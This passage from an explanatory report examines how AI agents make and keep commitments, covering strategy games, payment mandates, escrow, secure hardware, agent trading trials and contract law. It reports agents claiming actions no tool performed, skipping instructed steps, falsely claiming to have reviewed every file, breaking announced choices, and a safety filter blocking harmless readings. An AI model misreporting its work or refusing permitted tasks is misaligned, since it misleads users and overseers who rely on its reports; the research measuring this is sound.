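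### Strategies written in plain language

Glass had players submit short texts instead of code and used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to interpret them. In each round, one player either splits 60 equally with another or keeps all of it, and the model reads both texts to determine which choice the first player's strategy implies. Glass values an amount *v* at ln(1 + *v*), so keeping everything is worth 4.11 and keeping half is worth 3.43. Sharing therefore lowers the first player's payoff by 0.68 and gives the other player 3.43, which makes cooperation more attractive than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

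Mirror, which shares only with players that would share with it, scored highest of nine strategies. Its total was 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. When two Mirrors meet, their rule is equally consistent with both players sharing and with both taking. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, but here Claude, as the interpreter, decided that two Mirrors share because it reasoned that a reciprocal strategy is cooperative in nature. Glass points out that this outcome comes from the interpreter and not from the strategy, so a less generous interpreter could have both players take.

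GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 reinterpreted all 81 pairings and agreed with Opus on 79 and 78 of them, respectively. This is encouraging, but the models could be making the same mistake, and the nine texts are short and were not written to mislead. Fable's safety filters blocked eight readings involving one harmless strategy, so another model supplied them.

Two of the best strategies, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, always took from each other. Cooperation coalition punishes players who share with defectors, including those who share with everyone. Chivalry punishes anyone who would take from a player who always shares. Each strategy correctly reads the other's code as violating its own rule.

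### Trusting a similarity score

An agent might rely on a summary of its partner instead of reading the partner's code. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar their partner was to them, as a score from 0% to 100%, before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. At 100%, six models always cooperated.

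Many of the models reasoned that a similar partner would probably make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues formalise this by supposing that if one player changes its plan, the other makes the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keeps its original plan. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner 0. A player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection therefore earns *b* + 5(1 − *b*) = 5 − 4*b* on average. Cooperation is stable when *b* is at least 1/2, because switching then earns no more than the 3 from cooperating.

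However, the score does not bind the agents. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of cases at 80% similarity but never at 100%. The models cooperated about as much whatever data the score was based on, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise. A partner that could influence the score could easily mislead them.

### Code compared with a promise

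An agent can usually understand a promise but can't easily tell whether it will be kept. In Shi and colleagues' one-shot games, "I will order the cheap dish" was clear, yet models broke more than half of the announcements assigned to them. When a program is certain to run as shown, a partner can be unsure only about what it will do, and can reduce that doubt by using a better model or spending more time reading the code.

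A partner that has the code can also run it, with its own program as the opponent. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the code to determine what SPARC asks models to predict. If neither program makes random choices, one trial with the real inputs gives the exact result, which is much better than a guess that is right 88% of the time. This method fails if each program tries to run the other without a stopping rule.

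Even exact methods leave some cases unresolved. One of Duclaux and colleagues' eight programs cooperates only with opponents that defect against a program that always defects. FairBot does, so the first program cooperates with FairBot. To cooperate in return, FairBot would have to prove that its own search for a proof that the constant defector cooperates will fail, and nobody knows whether such a proof is short enough for FairBot to find.

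Code is better evidence than a promise when the partner can be sure that this code is what will run, that its owner can't replace it before it acts, and that it is simple enough to test. If an agent can rewrite its published program before the decision, the program only announces an intention. Most language agents also choose their actions by querying a model, and no short program describes what the model will do. Such an agent could still use a few lines of code, which its partner can run, for a single decision such as when to release a payment. For a commitment such as "I will check the figures carefully", there may be no such program, and the partner has to rely on the agent's word.

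## Agents in use: ability to perform, checking and enforcement

Agents in everyday use often make promises that their set-up gives them no way to keep, whereas a diner who announces the cheap dish can order it, and ContractSim's customers always had the money for the last payment. For example, a penalty can't make an agent without a scheduler send a reminder. At most, it gives the operator a reason to stop the agent from promising reminders.

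### Promises that nothing could carry out

Tang and colleagues measured how often agents make such promises. They gave 293 requests for later action to four models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. One request was "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". Each model worked in five set-ups, as a general assistant and as a support agent for a utility company. In half the runs, the researchers also told the agent in its prompt whether it would run again and what it would remember.

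A response failed if it promised something the set-up did not allow, or if it reported an action that no tool had performed ("Reminder set"). It also failed if the agent promised to act and had the right tool but never called it. This last failure is the closest to a broken promise, because the agent could have done what it said.

The table covers general assistants whose prompt did not describe when they would run.

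| Set-up | Failed responses |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Clock, calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| The same, plus a scheduler | 14.8% |
| The same, plus memory across conversations | 28.8% |
| The same, plus a way to pass requests to staff | 23.7% |

Without tools, the failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of cases, usually because it said it could not do what the user wanted. It also labelled all the responses, including its own, so its rate is less certain than the others.

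The 45.9% depends heavily on the mix of requests. Tang and colleagues wrote more than half of the requests from templates. Without tools, the small models failed on 51.7% of these, averaged over both roles, compared with 26.2% of the requests taken from voice-assistant commands and 12.0% of those from customer support. The labelling model also counted some honest refusals as failures. Allowing for that, they put the overall rate at 31.5% or more.

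They then tried three remedies. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Wrong refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State when the agent runs and what it remembers | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct it to call the right tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

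Stating the facts helped when the agent had no way to act, but it did not get agents to use a scheduler they had. Rewriting removed the most failures, but it only changes the text. If an agent forgot to set a reminder, the user learns that none is coming, but the reminder still isn't set.

An operator can run this check before releasing an agent. Another company's agent could run it only if the operator, or someone who has inspected the first agent, disclosed what tools that agent has.

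### Reports of work that did not happen

An agent that can do a job may still not do it, or may not do it in the way it agreed to. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to go through 50 files one at a time. The models also had a tool that could process all the files at once. With the default wording, no model complied in any of the 60 sessions, although Claude Sonnet 4 had agreed to do so in all ten of its sessions.

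This result may partly reflect an unclear instruction, since Shin gives the default wording as "check these files". When the prompt added "do NOT batch read", Claude Sonnet 4 complied fully, but GPT-4o still never did. The models also skipped instructions when no such shortcut was available. In 96% of sessions on another task, they skipped an instruction to mask personal data before analysing it.

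Agents also misreport what they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve recent models five file-review tasks, each small enough to fit in the model's context. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not look at every file, even though seeing one distinctive line of a file counted as looking at it.

In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The combined share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

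Smyth and colleagues make no claim about intent, and these reports concern past work, not future actions. The reports matter for commitments because a creditor often has only the debtor's word that it has performed. An agent that pays whenever it receives such a report will often pay for work that nobody did.

A partner can check an agent's report against a record that the agent did not write. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records of a session: the plan the agent states, the log of its tool calls, and its final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the software around it records the log. A partner with access to the log can therefore use it to check both what the agent promised and what it later claimed.

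An agent's text is a poor substitute for the log when checking whether the agent complied. In Shin's experiment, nine people saw only the agents' text, and their majority vote recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. Language models judging the same text were right 40% to 53% of the time, somewhat above the 33% expected from guessing, while checks of the log were at least 95% accurate. Shin also offers a proof that text cannot reveal whether an agent complied, but it covers only behaviour that leaves no trace in the text.

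A log can't show how carefully the agent worked, and the operator who owns it may withhold or edit it. A cryptographic signature can reveal later edits, but it can't show that the original entry was true.

### Signed payment authorisations

Signed records already form part of a published standard for payments. AP2, which Google introduced in 2025, lets an agent show that its user has authorised a purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases that the user approves directly and purchases that the agent makes alone. The second kind works as follows:

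1. The agent drafts limits on the purchase, such as a budget. The user approves and signs them on a screen that no language model controls. These signed limits, an "open mandate", include the agent's own cryptographic key.
2. The agent puts together an order, and the merchant signs a document that describes it.
3. The agent signs two "closed mandates", one for this order and one for the payment. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the merchant's document, so nobody can change the order afterwards without breaking the match.
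4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment against the limits and issues a credential for it.
5. The merchant checks the order against the limits, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for this order.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

All these checks must run in ordinary code, because the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. The records can later show what the user authorised and what the merchant offered. PayPal describes them to developers as "dispute-grade evidence" for merchants.

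They do not show whether the goods arrived or were any good, or whether the user's limits matched what the user wanted. An open mandate also does not commit the agent to buy anything. An agent with permission to spend 100 dollars can still decide not to buy, so a seller should not treat the permission as a promise. The specification does not cover how to resolve disputes or how one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another.

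One of its safeguards also depends on the agent, which may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This rule is meant to prevent several purchases on one permission. A merchant has no obvious way to know whether the agent has already used the same permission elsewhere, but the company that holds the payment details is better placed to notice.

Agents still buy very little. *The first agent payment was a pizza* (Neely, 2026) describes the first UK purchase by an AI agent using a cardless bank payment, an order for nine small pizzas in a regulator's trial programme. The agent belonged to the pizza chain, not to the customer. Uber told investors that outside agents accounted for four rides and about 500 food orders in the week of Halloween, or roughly one in 635,000 of its transactions. AP2's documentation lists e-wallets and real-time bank transfers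 as future additions.

### Escrow and smart contracts

Escrow protects a buyer who pays first and a seller who delivers first, because a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller has performed. A payment authorisation does not give them this protection. A smart contract can take the third party's place. It is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, so neither the buyer nor the seller can stop or change it alone.

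In the catering contract from ContractSim, the price averages 36 dollars per delivery. The customer would send 36 dollars to the program before each delivery. The caterer would check that the money was there and deliver, and the program would then release the payment, so the customer could no longer keep the last 6 dollars.

But the program can read only what is recorded on the blockchain. If the two sides are exchanging digital assets recorded there, it can transfer both in one step or neither. It cannot detect whether a pizza has been delivered, so somebody has to report that to it. The customer could refuse to confirm a delivery that took place, and the caterer could report one that didn't.

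Deposits can help. Suppose each side locks up twice the price, or 72 dollars. If the customer confirms delivery, it gets 36 dollars back and the caterer gets 108, which is its deposit plus the price. Otherwise the program keeps everything. A customer that has received the food gains 36 dollars by confirming, and a caterer that never delivers loses its 72 dollars.

This solution has two drawbacks. ContractSim's caterer had too little cash to pay the deposit, and the design lets the customer threaten not to confirm unless the caterer pays something extra. Carrying out that threat would cost the customer 36 dollars and the caterer 108, which puts the caterer in a weak bargaining position.

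Smart contracts have run on public blockchains for years, but using them for agreements between language agents is mostly a proposal. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) list devices that enforce commitments between agents as a research direction, and expect them to be most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements. According to the company Eco, AP2 already has an extension for paying in stablecoins (digital tokens that track a currency). Such a payment is escrow only if a program holds the money until delivery.

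### Identity and reputation

Someone cheated by an agent needs to know whom to pursue. Chan and colleagues propose *identity binding*, which verifies the identity of a person or company and then links it to an agent or its actions, as a number plate links a car to its owner. The identity need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action.

They also propose certificates for an agent's properties, such as which tools it can use. These would let a partner detect some empty promises. An agent ID would collect such information for one *instance* of an agent, meaning a model with a particular user, history, memory and set of tools.

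Knowing who is behind a promise isn't enough to predict whether the agent will keep it. A record of past conduct gives some evidence, as long as the agent can't discard it. Suppose newcomers start with a good reputation and everyone else cooperates with them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that takes a new identity before each game can defect every time and earn 5 instead of the 3 it would earn by cooperating. To remove this advantage, taking a new identity must reduce the agent's payoff by at least 2. Linking every agent to a legal person would make a new identity harder to get, since a company can't easily replace itself. Even then, a record becomes weaker evidence when the operator changes the prompt or the model.

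In 2025, Chan and colleagues wrote that agents had no way of identifying each other comparable to people's logins. Payment companies have since begun to address part of this problem. According to Eco, AP2 does not establish who an agent is, while Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol attaches a signed identity to the agent's web requests. This helps a shop recognise the agent but does not provide a shared record of the promises the agent has kept and broken.

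### Hardware that attests to a program

Open-source games require that the code an agent shows its partner is the code that runs, and secure processors can provide evidence of this. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) discusses *trusted execution environments*, isolated areas of a chip that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter.

The chip loads a program into this area, calculates the program's digital fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A partner checks the signature and compares the signed fingerprint with the fingerprint of the program it has inspected. For a language agent, the fingerprint would have to cover the model, the prompt and the surrounding software.

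Even then, the partner knows only which agent is running, not what it will decide. The operator could also ignore the decision. The protected area could prevent this by holding the only key that can sign the payment, so that no payment goes out unless the attested program approves it. Attackers may also get around the hardware. Researchers have inferred secrets from the timing of operations and patterns of memory access.

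Schlegel and Sun focus mainly on a different commitment, the commitment to forget. A buyer wants to inspect a secret before paying for it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. People can't solve this by promising to forget. With secure hardware, both sides could first verify a program that lets the buyer's agent read the secret, reports only whether the agent wants to buy it, and deletes everything if the answer is no.

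The attestation shows that this program ran, but it can't detect copies outside the protected area. The seller could still offer the same secret to others. The answer may also reveal information. For example, if the agent would refuse only because the buyer already knew the secret, a refusal would reveal that the buyer knew it.

Intel, AMD and other manufacturers already sell such hardware, and Schlegel and Sun cite measurements in which protection slowed AI models by no more than 7%. Their analysis of forgetting is theoretical, and they did not test whether language agents would make better deals with it.

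### Deals that people carried out

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports the clearest trial of agents making real deals. In December 2025, Claude briefly interviewed each of 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for them in an office chat channel, without asking for approval. In the market whose deals were real, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then brought in the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. One pair of agents had also arranged a day out with a dog, which took place.

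Anthropic does not report what share of deals people honoured, and the set-up made default unlikely. The participants were colleagues, and Anthropic had promised them that the exchanges would go ahead. It also gave each person a $100 budget, adjusted it for what their agent bought and sold, and paid out the balance afterwards. Anthropic was in effect providing escrow, so buyers could not withhold payment and only the delivery of goods depended on the participants.

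The trial is better evidence about what agents agree to. Anthropic ran two other markets in which a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, represented some of the participants. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same items for $2.68 more on average and bought them for $2.45 less, but people rated the deals as equally fair.

Agents can also agree to things their principals don't want. One participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices after chatting with each for about five minutes. When asked to compare two books, an agent agreed with its person 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that missing information about people's tastes hurt the market more than poor trading did.

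Neither market was set up to be hostile. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes an agent that ran a shop in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. Journalists talked it into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. If the owner of such a shop refused to hand over the goods, a court might have to decide whether the agent's agreement was binding.

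### When an agent's agreement binds a person

Laws on automated contracts have existed for more than 25 years. They were written for much simpler programs, but they generally bind people to the contracts their programs make. Anthropic therefore overstated the gap when it wrote, after Project Deal, that legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

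UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024. Model laws are templates that take effect only where a country enacts them. According to the UN Information Service (2024), this one covers contracts that involve AI, smart contracts and dealings between machines. A draft guide from UNCITRAL explains that it can be hard to trace the actions of an autonomous system to the will of a particular party.

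Article 7 of the model law mostly avoids that problem by not requiring anyone to trace them. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Nobody can escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

The shop's owner could therefore not disown the gift of the PlayStation just by saying that the agent had behaved strangely. But even when an action is attributed to the owner, Article 8 prevents the other side from relying on it if the owner could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the owner did not expect it. This rule would probably make it hard for journalists who had deliberately tricked the agent to rely on the gift. A signed payment mandate could be useful evidence, because a merchant that has seen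 the user's limits can hardly claim that it thought the user had agreed to exceed them.

In the 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer damages. The decision suggests that a company can't easily shift the blame to its software. It doesn't decide when an agent's promise binds a company, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract.

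Newer texts are still at an early stage. The European Law Institute, a private body that proposes legal reforms, adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could include in their contracts, but the institute had not approved them as of May 2026.

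In the meantime, some companies assign losses in their own terms. Neely reports that Citi holds customers responsible for losses if they give an outside agent access to their account, including losses from hacking. Wells Fargo also holds customers liable for what their agents do until they notify the bank. These terms settle who bears the loss between customer and bank, but a seller can't tell from them whether the agent had authority to make the deal.

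A partner with a valid claim may not find it worth pursuing. If a customer's agent withholds the last 6 dollars owed on a catering contract, suing the customer would cost the caterer far more than that. A company whose agents did this in 10,000 contracts would gain 60,000 dollars, while each caterer would have only 6 dollars to recover.
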